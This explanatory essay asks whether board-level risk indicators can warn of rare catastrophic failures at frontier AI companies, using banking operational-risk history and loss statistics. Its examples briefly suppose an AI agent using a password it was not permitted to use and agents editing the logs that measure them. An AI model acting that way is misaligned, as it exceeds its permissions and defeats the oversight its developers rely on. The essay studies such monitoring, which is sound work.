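# Can board-level risk indicators capture rare catastrophic failures of frontier AI?

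## What is a board-level risk indicator?

A board-level risk indicator is a number that a company reports to its directors as a proxy for the level of a risk, with a limit beyond which the company is expected to respond. Banks made the practice routine. *Key Risk Indicators*, a chapter in the textbook *Operational Risk Management*, cites a survey by the consultancy Protiviti from around the end of 2014, which found such indicators among the primary information in 68% of operational risk reports. Yet the chapter's author knows of only five, or perhaps ten, financial firms at most that are fully satisfied with their indicators.

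Researchers have since proposed the same practice for companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that run on them. The proposals concern three kinds of failure. In mass-casualty misuse, someone uses a model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to do comparable harm by other means. In loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. In theft of a dangerous model, someone copies its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and can then run it without the company's safeguards.

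All of these would be tail events, so called because they lie in the long, thin end of a distribution of losses, where losses are very rare and very large. *Operational risk* (2026), a set of guidelines from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervision, refers to "low probability and high severity events". It uses the phrase when describing scenario analysis, in which experts meet to work out how a disaster could unfold. It lists metrics separately, as a source of early warning. Even in banking, then, the standard-setters do not rely on indicators alone to deal with tail events.

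### The board and what reaches it

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026) defines a bank's board as "the body that supervises management". The board approves the strategy, chooses the chief executive, helps set how much risk the bank will take and checks that the bank stays within that limit. Senior management runs the bank and turns what the board has approved into policies and limits. Large banks also have a risk committee, a smaller group of directors who hear regularly from the chief risk officer about limits and breaches. The guidelines expect directors to question what managers tell them. The boards of AI companies differ in what they can see and stop, but the basic division of labour is the same.

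Most of what a director knows about risk comes through management in condensed form. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), a guide for risk managers, sets out four levels of reporting: individual teams, business units, senior management and the board. Teams need detailed indicators for their own activities, while the board needs a relatively small number that cover the whole organisation.

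Suppose an engineer at an AI company reads the log of a test in which an agent, told to repair some software, found and used a password it had no permission to use. The engineer's team counts 14 such runs in 10,000. The head of the unit reports the rate and notes that it has risen. Senior management sees the rate beside thirty others. A director sees an amber square on a page with four other squares, and cannot tell from it whether the password opened an empty test database or the store of model weights.

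Some of this narrowing is deliberate. Directors have little time, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants the risk information they receive to be "prioritised, concise, and fully contextualised". Some is unintended. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that people at every level of a company have reasons to pass on good news, so bad news can drop out at each step until the leadership systematically underestimates the risk. The Institute of Operational Risk also matches reporting frequency to seniority, with daily reports for line managers and yearly ones for the executive board, and lists a "lack of sense of urgency" among the drawbacks of less frequent reports.

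### A dashboard of five indicators

Suppose the invented company gives its board the page below every quarter. Green means the reading is inside the board's limit. Amber means it is still inside the limit but close enough that management has to explain it and prepare a response. Red means it is outside the limit and the board has to make a decision.

| Indicator | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
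| Biology score: share of weapons-related test tasks that the newest model completes | Below 30%: little help to an attacker; work continues | 30–50%: management tests more often and prepares stronger filters | Above 50%: real help to an attacker; work continues only if the filters meet their minimum |
| Filter strength: share of testers' attempts to get such help that the safeguards stop | 97% or more: above the minimum, with room to spare | 95–97%: only just sufficient; management strengthens the filters | Below 95%: insufficient; work stops if the biology score is also red |
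| Unauthorised actions: test runs per 10,000 in which an agent exceeds its permissions | Fewer than 5: agents keep their present access | 5–20: management finds the cause and reports back | More than 20: agents lose access to sensitive systems until the board agrees to restore it |
| Overdue security repairs on the machines that hold model weights | None: protection against theft is as planned | 1–3, all less than two weeks late: the head of security explains | More than 3, or any later than that: the weights are more exposed than the board accepts |
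| Serious incidents: confirmed cases of real-world harm in the past quarter | None | One, which staff contained quickly | Two or more, or any that staff failed to contain |

The limits set for the indicators express the board's risk appetite. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, defines risk appetite in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) as the total level and types of risk that an institution will take on to meet its objectives. The institution's board approves a written statement of its risk appetite, and the executives translate the statement into limits for each part of the business. The Financial Stability Board notes that the meanings of "appetite", "tolerance" and "limits" vary slightly between writers.

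The biology score and the rate of unauthorised actions are key risk indicators (KRIs), which are proxies for the level of a risk. Filter strength and overdue repairs are key control indicators (KCIs), which are proxies for how well a safeguard works. Whether an indicator is a KRI or a KCI depends partly on who is reading it. The Institute of Operational Risk gives the example of trades that a bank has made but not yet confirmed with the other party. The number of unconfirmed trades measures a control for the team that confirms them, but a risk for the team that later has to settle them.

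A threshold is the value at which an indicator triggers a response, and an indicator can have several. In one of the Institute's examples, a company reports staff turnover to a risk committee when it exceeds 20% and to the board when it exceeds 25%. Thresholds that are too tight cause false alarms, which teach people to ignore the alerts, while thresholds that are too loose alert the company too late. The Institute therefore advises firms to collect at least six months of data, and preferably a year, before setting any threshold. An AI company that replaces its best model every few months will rarely have a year of data from the same system.

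A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, as the biology score can when nobody has yet misused the model. A lagging indicator, such as the count of serious incidents, measures harm that has already occurred. Managers prefer leading indicators, but the Institute warns that truly leading ones are rare, and that extending a past trend into the future does not create one. It also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. For example, engineers at the invented company could raise the filter score by tuning the filters to the testers' favourite tricks, without making real attacks any harder.

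Board-level risk indicators developed around operational risk, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision defines as the risk of loss from failed or inadequate processes, people and systems, or from outside events. An AI agent misusing a password fits this definition reasonably well. The concept fits an AI catastrophe less well because a bank's operational losses fall primarily on the bank, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no connection to the company.

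### From a tolerance to a threshold

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, offer a way to derive limits that would otherwise look arbitrary, such as 50% on a biology test. They begin with a risk tolerance, a ceiling that the developer commits not to exceed. (The Basel Committee uses "tolerance" to mean the variation around its risk appetite that a bank will accept.) Ideally the ceiling combines probability and severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer can instead limit the probability of a described scenario, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

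Campos and colleagues would rather have regulators set the risk tolerance, as happens in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach that many hours. When Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025, no AI developer had stated a tolerance in these terms.

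The next step is to build a risk model, which describes how the harm would come about and gives a probability for each stage. Experts have to supply many of the numbers. For instance, they might judge which hacking task an AI model would have to master before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. A set of such tasks becomes the KRI. Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold that the safeguards must meet if the AI model's capability reaches the KRI threshold. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third. In the paper's fictional example, an AI model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, requires "security level 3", a grade of protection for the model's weights, to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

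The calculation behind the top two rows of the invented dashboard could go as follows. Experts expect ten serious attempts a year to use the model in a biological attack. They judge that each attempt would have a 2% chance of success if the model had a biology score of 50% and no filters. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The board's tolerance is 1%, which is lax for such a disaster but keeps the arithmetic simple. To meet it, the company must cut the chance per attempt to about 0.1%, because 1 − 0.999^10 is just under 1%. The filters must therefore stop 95% of attempts, which is the red line in the filter row. If a later model doubled the unfiltered chance to 4%, the minimum would rise to 97.5%, and a filter score of 96% would no longer be enough.

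If the safeguards cannreach their minimum, Campos and colleagues require the developer to pause development until they can. They add that developers have few safeguards against the most consequential risks. In practice, that leaves companies to adjust the model's capability. They also want measurement to continue throughout training, since a loss of control could happen before release.

The weak point in the chain is the 2%, which is a judgement about an event that nobody has been able to count. If the true figure is 10%, filters that stop 95% of attempts leave a 0.5% chance of disaster per attempt, and the yearly chance is nearly 5%, about five times the tolerance. The readings in both rows would not change. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. Judging by one company framework, which *Evaluating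 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores at 22% for its KRIs, published practice can fall well short even of their scheme.

Another problem is that the row for unauthorised actions has no control indicator. For models already capable of serious harm, Campos and colleagues call for "assurance processes", which are ways of producing positive evidence that a model will not cause such harm. They knew of none that offered strong guarantees for large language models.

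### Three meanings of "capture"

Whether a page like this can capture a rare catastrophe depends on what it is meant to do, and the standard definitions differ on that. The Institute of Operational Risk said in 2010 that a risk indicator gives the level of exposure at a particular moment. *Risk Reporting & Key Risk Indicators*, a set of company case studies from North Carolina State University, defines key risk indicators as metrics that provide an early signal of increasing exposure. Later guidance from the Institute of Operational Risk says boards use them to check whether the firm is operating within its risk appetite. That check is useful only if someone acts on the result.

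In the most demanding sense, an indicator captures a catastrophe if directors can use it to estimate the catastrophe's probability well enough to tell a year with a 1% chance from a year with a 5% chance. None of the five rows does this by itself. Any probability has to come from the risk model behind the page, and so depends on the guesses built into that model.

An indicator can warn of a disaster without measuring its probability, just as a smoke alarm is useful to people who don't know the yearly probability of a fire in their house. An indicator gives warning if it crosses its limit early enough before the disaster for somebody to respond, and if false alarms are rare enough that directors keep paying attention.

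In terms of decisions, an indicator captures a catastrophe if it leads someone with authority to prevent it, for example by delaying a release or cutting off agents' access to sensitive systems. Good estimates and timely warnings do not guarantee this. A board can see a red rating, accept management's assurance that a repair is on its way, and move to the next item. Conversely, a firm rule to stop at a certain test score may prevent a disaster even if nobody had estimated its probability.

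*Six steps for preventive KRIs*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, describes a check that helps to distinguish a failure to warn from a failure to act. After an incident, the company looks up what colour the relevant indicator was. If it was green, the indicator may have been irrelevant or its threshold wrong. If it was red, the indicator may have been sound, and the company has to ask why nobody acted. The check suits a bank that has small incidents every month, but it comes too late for a catastrophe. If a red indicator leads to preventive action and no incident follows, that success is hard to tell from a false alarm.

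## How much can past losses tell a board about a rare disaster?

A company that has never had a catastrophe can still use the length of its clean record as one piece of data about its risk. A long record is some evidence that the risk is low, but much weaker evidence than most people would guess.

### What a clean record can show

If a disaster has the same probability p every year, independently of other years, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians take the highest plausible p to be the value that gives such a run only a 5% chance. This 95% upper bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After ten years without a disaster, the bound is still 26% a year. (The 3/n approximation gives 30%, and it becomes more accurate as n grows.) To show that the yearly rate is below 1 in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 years without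 a disaster.

The bound is a worst case, and a director may care more about which of two rates is more believable. The probability of ten clean years is 0.99^10, or 90%, if the true rate is 1% a year, and 0.9^10, or 35%, if it is 10%. Ten clean years are thus just over two and a half times as likely under the lower rate. A director who began with the two rates equally likely should now put 72% on the lower one, while a director who began 80% sure of the higher rate should still be 61% sure of it.

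| Clean years | Highest yearly rate still plausible (95% bound) | Odds in favour of 1% over 10% | Odds in favour of 0.1% over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1.6 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 17 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 3% | 14,000 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

Ten years without a disaster is very weak evidence about whether the yearly risk is 1% or 5%. It favours the lower rate by only 1.5 to 1, and a board would have to wait about 73 disaster-free years for odds of 20 to 1. A single disaster is much stronger evidence, favouring a 10% yearly rate over a 1% rate by ten to one, which is enough to offset the evidence from about 24 disaster-free years.

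Companies can pool their records, but pooling helps less than it seems to. Five AI developers with four clean years each have 20 company-years between them, which gives an upper bound of about 14%. That figure assumes that the five are alike and that their outcomes are independent. If they train their models in similar ways and rely on the same kinds of safeguard, they share many weaknesses, and their pooled record provides closer to four years of evidence than twenty. The formula also assumes that p stays constant. A clean year with a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon provides almost no evidence about the risk from a successor that can.

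### Why averages mislead

Banks do have thousands of losses to count, but whether enough small losses can be used to estimate the size of the big ones depends on the tail of the distribution.

A Pareto distribution is a standard model of a heavy tail. The chance that a loss exceeds x times the minimum is x^(−α), where the exponent α sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1.2 and the minimum loss is $1 million, half of all losses are below $1.8 million, but the mean is $6 million. One loss in a hundred exceeds $46 million, and those losses average almost $280 million. The largest 1% of losses therefore account for about 46% of the expected loss, and the largest 0.1% account for 32%. In general, the largest fraction q of losses accounts for a share of q^(1 − 1/α), which is q^(1/6) in this example.

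A company that has recorded 100 such losses has a 37% chance of having seen none from the top 1%. In that case its average loss will probably be around $3.2 million, little more than half the true mean, and the company could not detect the error from its own data. It also could not rely on the usual margin of error, which depends on the variance, because a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 or less has infinite variance.

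Real bank losses are lopsided in a similar way. *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, by Curti and Migueis, covers operational losses at 38 large US banks from 2000 to 2017. The median loss per bank per quarter was about $12 million, but the average was $183 million, almost three times the 75th percentile. Some of the gap between the median and the average comes from differences in bank size, but extreme events account for much of it.

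On the hypothetical dashboard, the count of serious incidents doesn't reflect their size, and an average cost per incident would hide how much they vary. Nobody knows whether harms from AI follow a Pareto distribution or, if they do, what the exponent is. But if the tail is anywhere near as heavy as in the example, a board that watches the typical incident is watching the part of the distribution that contributes least to the expected harm.

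### Alarms about things that almost never happen

Instead of relying on past losses, directors could look for an indicator that detects danger while it is present, but when danger is rare, most of the indicator's warnings can be false. Suppose dangerous conditions exist in 1 quarter in 1,000, and an indicator turns red in 90% of dangerous quarters and 5% of safe ones. Over 100,000 quarters, it would turn red in 90 of the 100 dangerous quarters and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. About 1 in 57 of those 5,085 red readings would be correct.

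A red reading still raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 1.8%. For a catastrophe, that is easily enough to justify a few days of investigation, though many directors would balk at cancelling a product over it. If a second indicator had the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first one's, the chance of danger when both turned red would be about one in four. However, both would turn red in only 81% of the dangerous quarters, and two tests that one team runs on one model will rarely have independent errors.

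For half of a single indicator's red readings to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, or one false alarm in roughly 280 years of quarterly reports. By the 3/n rule, a company would need more than 800 years of safe quarters without a false alarm to show that the indicator had reached that rate. The 90% detection rate is even harder to check, because it can only be estimated from dangerous quarters, and hardly anyone has observed one.

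### The banks' attempt to measure the tail

Banks spent more than a decade trying to quantify the risk of rare disasters. Basel II, the capital rules published by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 2004, required them to hold capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) against operational risk. With a supervisor's approval, a bank could calculate the amount using its own models, under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). The model had to estimate the total operational loss that the bank would exceed in only one year in a thousand. The bank needed five years of its own loss data, or three if it was new to the approach.

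Most AMA banks used the loss distribution approach to estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year loss from five years of data. The bank sorted its losses into cells by business line and type of event. For each cell, it fitted one distribution to the number of losses in a year and another to the size of a loss. It then simulated a year by drawing a number of losses from the first distribution, drawing a size for each loss from the second, and adding up the sizes. After simulating a million years, the bank took the annual total that only the worst thousand years had exceeded. It combined the cells using an assumption about how much their bad years coincide.

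A bank's own losses were only one input. Banks also had to use losses from other firms, scenario analysis, and what the rules called business environment and internal control factors, which banks usually measured with KRIs. *Supervising Operational Risks* (Kim and Won, 2011) repeats figures that the Basel Committee gathered from 42 AMA banks in 2008. Scenario analysis, which relies on experts' judgement, made the largest direct contribution to capital, at 55%, more than the banks' own losses did. The control factors made the smallest, at 11%. The four shares add up to more than 100%, so they can only be a rough guide.

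A hypothetical bank shows why the results were unstable. It has 20 losses a year above $1 million, so five years of data give it 100, and it fits a Pareto distribution to them with an exponent of 1.2. In a tail this heavy, a single huge loss accounts for most of the total in an extreme year. The once-in-a-thousand-years annual total is therefore close to the size that only one loss in 20,000 exceeds, about $4 billion. But with 100 losses the exponent has a standard error of 0.12, and an exponent one standard error lower or higher changes the estimate to about $10 billion or $2 billion, respectively. If the bank then has one more loss, of $1 billion, and refits the curve, its estimate rises from $4 billion to about $7 billion, even though the bank is run the same way as before.

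This all assumes that a Pareto curve is the right one. Several families of curve may fit the 100 observed losses about equally well but give very different estimates of the one-in-20,000 loss. In *Operational and Cyber Risks in the Financial Sector*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues applied different methods to real losses from several countries, and their estimates of extreme operational loss ranged from 6% to 12% of gross income. They also found that banks took more than a year on average to discover a loss and recognise it in their books, so the most recent data were always incomplete. Because capital is expensive, every bank also had a reason to prefer whichever defensible model produced the lowest estimate.

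The Basel Committee explained why it was giving up the AMA in a 2016 consultation document, *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk*. It objected that the AMA was inherently complex and that banks modelled in so many different ways that nobody could compare the results, which had "eroded confidence" in capital ratios. Schwartz (2016), in *Basel Consults on Overhaul of Operational Risk Management*, quotes a further complaint that the old methods as a whole had left some banks with too little capital. These are objections to the AMA as a regulatory tool, and the Committee did not argue that the tail is impossible to estimate. Some practitioners thought the Committee was overreacting. The Institute of Operational Risk welcomed several features of the replacement but held that, as designed at the time, it did not improve on the AMA.

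The final version, which the Committee adopted in December 2017, does not estimate a once-in-a-thousand-years loss. The bank starts with a charge that rises with the size of its business, as measured from its accounts, and multiplies it by ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8), where B is the charge itself and L is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. When L equals B, the multiplier is 1. If the bank's losses double from there, the multiplier rises only to 1.24, and if the bank has had no losses for ten years, it falls to 0.54. National regulators may also fix the multiplier at 1 and ignore past losses. By the time Curti and Migueis wrote, the European Union and Canada had signalled that they would do this.

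American regulators have been slower. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains that the largest US banks still calculate their capital requirements twice, once with standard formulas and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter of the two. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed ending the use of banks' own models and adopting a single set of standard methods, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The proposal also drops the loss multiplier, as the consultancy Onepoint notes in *Basel III Endgame*. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026), published by Reuters on 1 December, reported that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision expected a final vote before the end of the year. If the agencies adopt the proposal, a US bank's capital requirement for operational risk will depend on the type and volume of its business and no longer on its own past losses.

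### What past losses do predict

While regulators were still deciding whether to include past losses in the formula, Curti and Migueis, two economists in the Federal Reserve System, tested how much information those losses hold. They knew of no earlier test, although banks had been fitting models to past losses for well over a decade.

Their data covered 300,549 losses of at least $20,000 each, worth more than $230 billion in total. For each quarter, they predicted a bank's total loss from its losses over the previous four quarters, allowing for its size, profitability, capital, mix of income and several other characteristics. Those characteristics alone explained 68% of the variation, and adding the number and average size of past losses raised this to 78%. A 1% increase in the number of losses over the past year predicted a 0.85% increase in total losses the following quarter, while a 1%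 increase in their average size predicted an increase of only 0.39%.

Curti and Migueis think a bank's loss record reflects things that are hard to measure directly and slow to change, such as its culture and the quality of its controls, rather than past losses causing later ones. The number of losses is a better guide than their average size because it is steadier, while a single extreme event can greatly change the average. When they compared each bank only with its own past, the number of losses predicted almost as well as before, but the average size no longer predicted anything. This comparison is the closest to a board's position, since directors mostly watch one company over time.

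Other banks' losses also helped to predict a bank's own, even after the economists had allowed for that bank's history, and the number of losses was again the useful measure. An index that scores the quality of a bank's risk management function had a correlation of only 5% with later losses and added nothing useful to the forecast. The number of open criticisms from Federal Reserve examiners did somewhat better, and improved the forecast slightly when combined with past losses.

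The study also found that a 1% increase in the number of past losses was associated with a 0.89% rise in the 95th percentile of the next quarter's losses. A 1% increase in the average size of past losses was associated with a 0.98% rise, but that estimate was much less certain. Losses at the 95th percentile are bad but not catastrophic. Curti and Migueis describe them as one-in-20-year losses, but their data are quarterly, so a bank would exceed that level in about one quarter in 20, or once every five years. They acknowledge that the 95th percentile falls short of the 99.9% standard in the capital rules, and that the estimates become less certain at higher percentiles, where they depend on a handful of observations.

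All 38 banks took part in stress tests that the Federal Reserve introduced after the financial crisis, so the sample also excludes any bank that had already collapsed, such as Lehman Brothers. Directors would not always have known about the losses behind the forecasts, because the main analysis dates each loss to when it occurred, which may be long before anyone discovered it. However, the results held when Curti and Migueis instead used the dates on which banks recorded the losses in their accounts.

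### Do risk indicators predict losses?

A count of past losses is a lagging indicator. Boards prefer forward-looking indicators, but direct tests of these are scarce. Such a test requires data on both daily operations and losses. *Modernising operational risk management in financial institutions via data-driven causal factors analysis* (Cornwell, Bilson and colleagues, 2023), a review of data-driven research on the causes of operational losses at financial firms, found that few studies combined the two.

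Kim and Won ran one of the few. Korean banks were each tracking an average of 193 KRIs, with definitions that varied from bank to bank. The two researchers chose 30 that six large banks could report in the same form, including minutes of internet banking failure, breaches of traders' position limits and the number of staff on sick leave. They adjusted each reading for the size of the bank, rated it from 1 to 5, and averaged the ratings into a monthly index running from January 2007 to June 2010. The index had little relation to the number of losses in the same month. It did have a correlation of 0.53 with the number six months later, and Kim and Won report that it explained 35% of the variation. (With a single predictor, that share should be the square of the correlation, or 28%, so the two figures do not quite match.)

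Six months' notice would be valuable to any board, but the result is fragile. Only about 36 monthly observations remain after allowing for the lag. Kim and Won chose six months because the correlation was highest there, which makes the result look stronger than it is, and they did not test the index on later data. Both series also drifted over the period, and two drifting series can look related by chance. Kim and Won tested for this and still found a link, though they cautioned that it might be too early to judge how useful the index is. Most importantly, they predicted the number of losses above 10 million won, then roughly $9,000, so their data cannot show whether the index would have moved before a loss a hundred thousand times larger.

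The indicators firms use in practice have probably had less scrutiny than these 30. According to *Causal analysis of operational risk for deriving effective key risk indicators*, firms typically build KRIs from whatever metrics they already have, and often make up for weak ones by adding more. Richard Cech, a senior US bank examiner, complained in *Fed examiner calls on banks to rethink KRIs* that the indicators often don't accurately reflect a bank's exposures. Adding weak indicators also makes the false-alarm problem worse. If each indicator independently gives a false red in 5% of quarters, a board with five indicators would see at least one false red in 23% of quarters, and a board with thirty would see at least one in 79%.

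### What could carry over to AI

No AI company has a loss history like the banks', and hopefully none will ever have one for catastrophes. The finding most likely to apply to AI companies is that the frequency of past losses helps predict future ones. An AI company can count unauthorised actions by agents, filter failures and late security fixes each week. If Curti and Migueis are right about why frequency is predictive, a rising count suggests that some part of the company's controls or culture has deteriorated, and that larger failures that depend on the same controls have become more likely.

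That inference holds only where small and large failures share their causes. Theft of model weights is probably closest to the banking case, because the neglect that leaves a minor system exposed can also expose the weights. An agent that borrows a password and an agent that evades its developers' control may also share a cause, depending largely on why the first agent borrowed the password. Misuse by a skilled group trying to make a biological weapon seems different, because thousands of clumsy requests from curious users reveal little about whether such a group exists. The nearest equivalent in the bank data may be damage to physical assets, which comes largely from storms and other outside events. It was the only type of loss whose past total did not predict its future total.

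Another obstacle is how quickly AI developers replace their models. In the bank data, the frequency of losses was informative within a year, but their size took two or three years to become informative. An AI developer will have gone through several generations of models in that time. Counts that reflect its security staff and habits should keep some of their meaning, since these may persist from one model to the next, but counts that reflect a particular model's behaviour have to restart with each new model.

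AI companies could still copy Kim and Won's method. Minor incidents are common enough for a company to check whether the indicators on its dashboard rise before the number of incidents does. An indicator that cannot predict even minor incidents would need some other justification to stay on the dashboard. Data on other banks' losses is useful to a bank, which is a reason for AI developers to share their records of incidents and near misses, though near misses raise problems of their own.

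Even if a test of this kind succeeded, the board would learn how much its risk had changed but not how high it was. In the bank data, when the number of losses doubled, the total expected the following quarter was about 80% higher. If the same ratio held for an AI catastrophe, which nobody has shown, a board that saw incidents double could conclude that its yearly risk had risen by 80%. But the incident count would look the same whether the risk had started at 1 in 100,000 or at 1%. An 80% increase would leave the first risk still below 1 in 50,000, and most directors would carry on, while it would raise the second to 1.8%.

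## What did the indicators show before large bank losses?

After a very large loss, a bank or its regulator usually orders an inquiry, and investigators spend months reading emails, limit reports and committee papers. Their findings are the best available evidence of what risk indicators showed before a disaster, who received them and what those people did. In all five cases below, from 2008 to 2023, at least one measurement pointed to trouble weeks or months before the disaster, but the directors rarely saw it in a form that would have worried them.

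### Seventy-four alerts about one trader

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that Jérôme Kerviel, a trader in its Delta One team, had secretly bet €49 billion on a rise in share indices. Closing the positions over three days cost €6.4 billion. Kerviel had also hidden a profit of €1.5 billion from 2007, so the net loss was €4.9 billion. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's General Inspection department, reconstructs how he did it.

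Kerviel's desk measured this danger by its net position (its bets on a rise minus its bets on a fall), which had a limit of €125 million. Kerviel kept the figure down by entering fake trades in the opposite direction and cancelling them before anyone asked the other party for confirmation. The inspectors found 947 of these trades. His manager checked the net position against the limit and saw only occasional small breaches. The indicator could not reveal a position Kerviel chose to hide, because it was calculated from records he could change. An AI company would have the same problem if it measured its agents' behaviour from logs the agents could edit.

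Signs of the false trades appeared elsewhere in the bank. Between June 2006 and January 2008, staff raised 74 anomalies, found through eleven kinds of check, in emails about Kerviel's trades. Nearly all the emails came from control departments. The inspectors linked 39 of the anomalies directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could establish no link for the other 10. In May 2007, an employee noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In June, accountants comparing the books of two parts of the group found gaps of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. In July, someone spotted a trade with a nominal value of €7 billion and a fictitious counterparty.

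Staff dealt with each alert separately. The accountants who found the billion-euro gap followed their procedures by asking another department for an explanation, and accepted the answer that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty. They did not tell their superiors because no procedure required it. The market risk team, which raised 25 of the alerts, attributed them to recurring computer faults, notified Kerviel and his managers, and made sure that the figures returned to normal. Kerviel could often make the figures return to normal himself by cancelling or altering a trade. PwC (2008), which reviewed the controls for a committee of the board, found that the bank had no systematic way to combine warning signs and report them to more senior staff. PwC also thought that staff had confused clearing a discrepancy with checking that the explanation for it was true. A dashboard that tracked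 how quickly staff resolved discrepancies could therefore have shown no problem for most of 2007.

Kerviel's managers also had warning signs. He declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times his figure for the previous year and 59% of his desk's total. About €25 million of that supposedly came from a strategy that inspectors later estimated had earned him around €3 million. In November 2007, the derivatives exchange Eurex sent two letters asking about his trading, including purchases of 6,000 futures contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The bank forwarded Kerviel's explanations to Eurex.

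The most revealing figure was the cost of financing guarantee deposits, broken down by trading account. The bank had to pay these deposits on real futures contracts, and fictitious trades did not reduce them. From April 2007, Kerviel's trading accounted for an average of a quarter of the equity derivatives division's net deposits at one clearing broker, and for up to 60% in early November. The staff who paid the deposits looked only at the total. A monthly spreadsheet gave the breakdown, but it went to one executive five levels above Kerviel, a level the inspectors considered too high for analysing such detail. The two managers directly above Kerviel, who could have recognised the anomaly, did not receive it.

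No indicator tracked the nominal size of positions (before subtracting opposing bets) or the trades that staff cancelled or changed. The inspectors thought that monitoring these would probably have exposed the fraud.

The alert that finally exposed Kerviel's fictitious trades began like the others. On 7 January 2008, a daily dashboard showed a very high exposure to one counterparty, and staff suspected an error. The employee handling the matter later admitted she had not understood Kerviel's explanation. On 9 January he cancelled the eight trades responsible, and the next day the alert disappeared and the risk department closed the case. But the accounts department had received a copy of the data on 8 January to calculate how much capital the bank needed, so the eight trades were still in its calculation a week later. An accountant who could not follow Kerviel's explanation took it to a manager.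 After three days of emails and meetings, someone decided to call the supposed counterparty and found that the trades did not exist. Kerviel could not erase this alert because it came from a copy of the records that he no longer controlled, and this time the people who did not understand his explanation kept asking questions.

None of the alerts on the inspectors' list is recorded as reaching the board. In Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008), the board's special committee also complains that the bank had been slow to make fixes its auditors had already called for. Directors might have learned more about this risk from a control indicator such as the number of overdue fixes than from any measure of the trading.

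### Eight months over the limit

Credit Suisse's warnings about Archegos, a firm that invested the financier Bill Hwang's fortune, were much harder to overlook. Archegos used swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos any gains on a set of shares and Archegos paid the bank any losses. If the shares fell and Archegos could not pay, the bank would bear any loss that Archegos's collateral did not cover.

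Credit Suisse estimated what its exposure to its client Archegos would be if markets fell, and set a limit on that estimate. According to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), based on an investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss for a committee of the bank's board, the estimate was above $600 million by 16 July 2020, more than 240% of the limit. Six days later it was $828 million. It then exceeded the limit in almost every one of the roughly 35 weeks before Archegos defaulted on 26 March 2021.

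The bank's risk could grow without any new decision because of how it took collateral. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor, some of the swaps had static margins, so the client's leverage changed as prices moved. If a client posts $10 against $100 of shares and the shares double in price, the same $10 covers only 5% of the position. The supervisor also notes that the risk team closest to Archegos was part of Prime Services, the business that earned fees from it.

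Many people at the bank knew about the breaches. A committee that oversaw risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in March 2021. The bank's rules implied a demand for another $3 billion in collateral, but Fortune (2021) reported that the head of the Prime Services risk team told staff to ask for less than half of that, and that Archegos ignored the request. BNN Bloomberg adds that the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos before the collapse. "Archegos was discussed, but it was not escalated," the chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, told reporters. By his account, the news never reached the head of the investment bank, and he himself learned of a $20 billion exposure only at the last moment.

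Credit Suisse had ways to report risk to its senior leaders. The Risk.net article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that US rules require the board or chief executive of a swap-dealing unit to review quarterly reports on its risk exposures. The bank also had a senior committee to pass on important risk information. It isn't clear who looked at the quarterly reports, and the article notes that Paul, Weiss did not discuss the rules.

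The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse* puts the bank's loss at over $5.5 billion. The indicator did badly on the most demanding test, predicting the size of the loss, since even $828 million was a small fraction of it. But it was an excellent warning, because it crossed its limit eight months before the loss and stayed above it. However, a limit that a business can exceed for 35 weeks without consequence no longer constrains the business, and people who see a red indicator every week come to treat red as normal.

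### When the measure changes

At JPMorgan Chase, the most important risk indicator fell while the risk was rising. In 2012, the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office held them in London, and their size earned one of its traders the nickname "the London Whale". In its 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012, about four every working day. Managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits.

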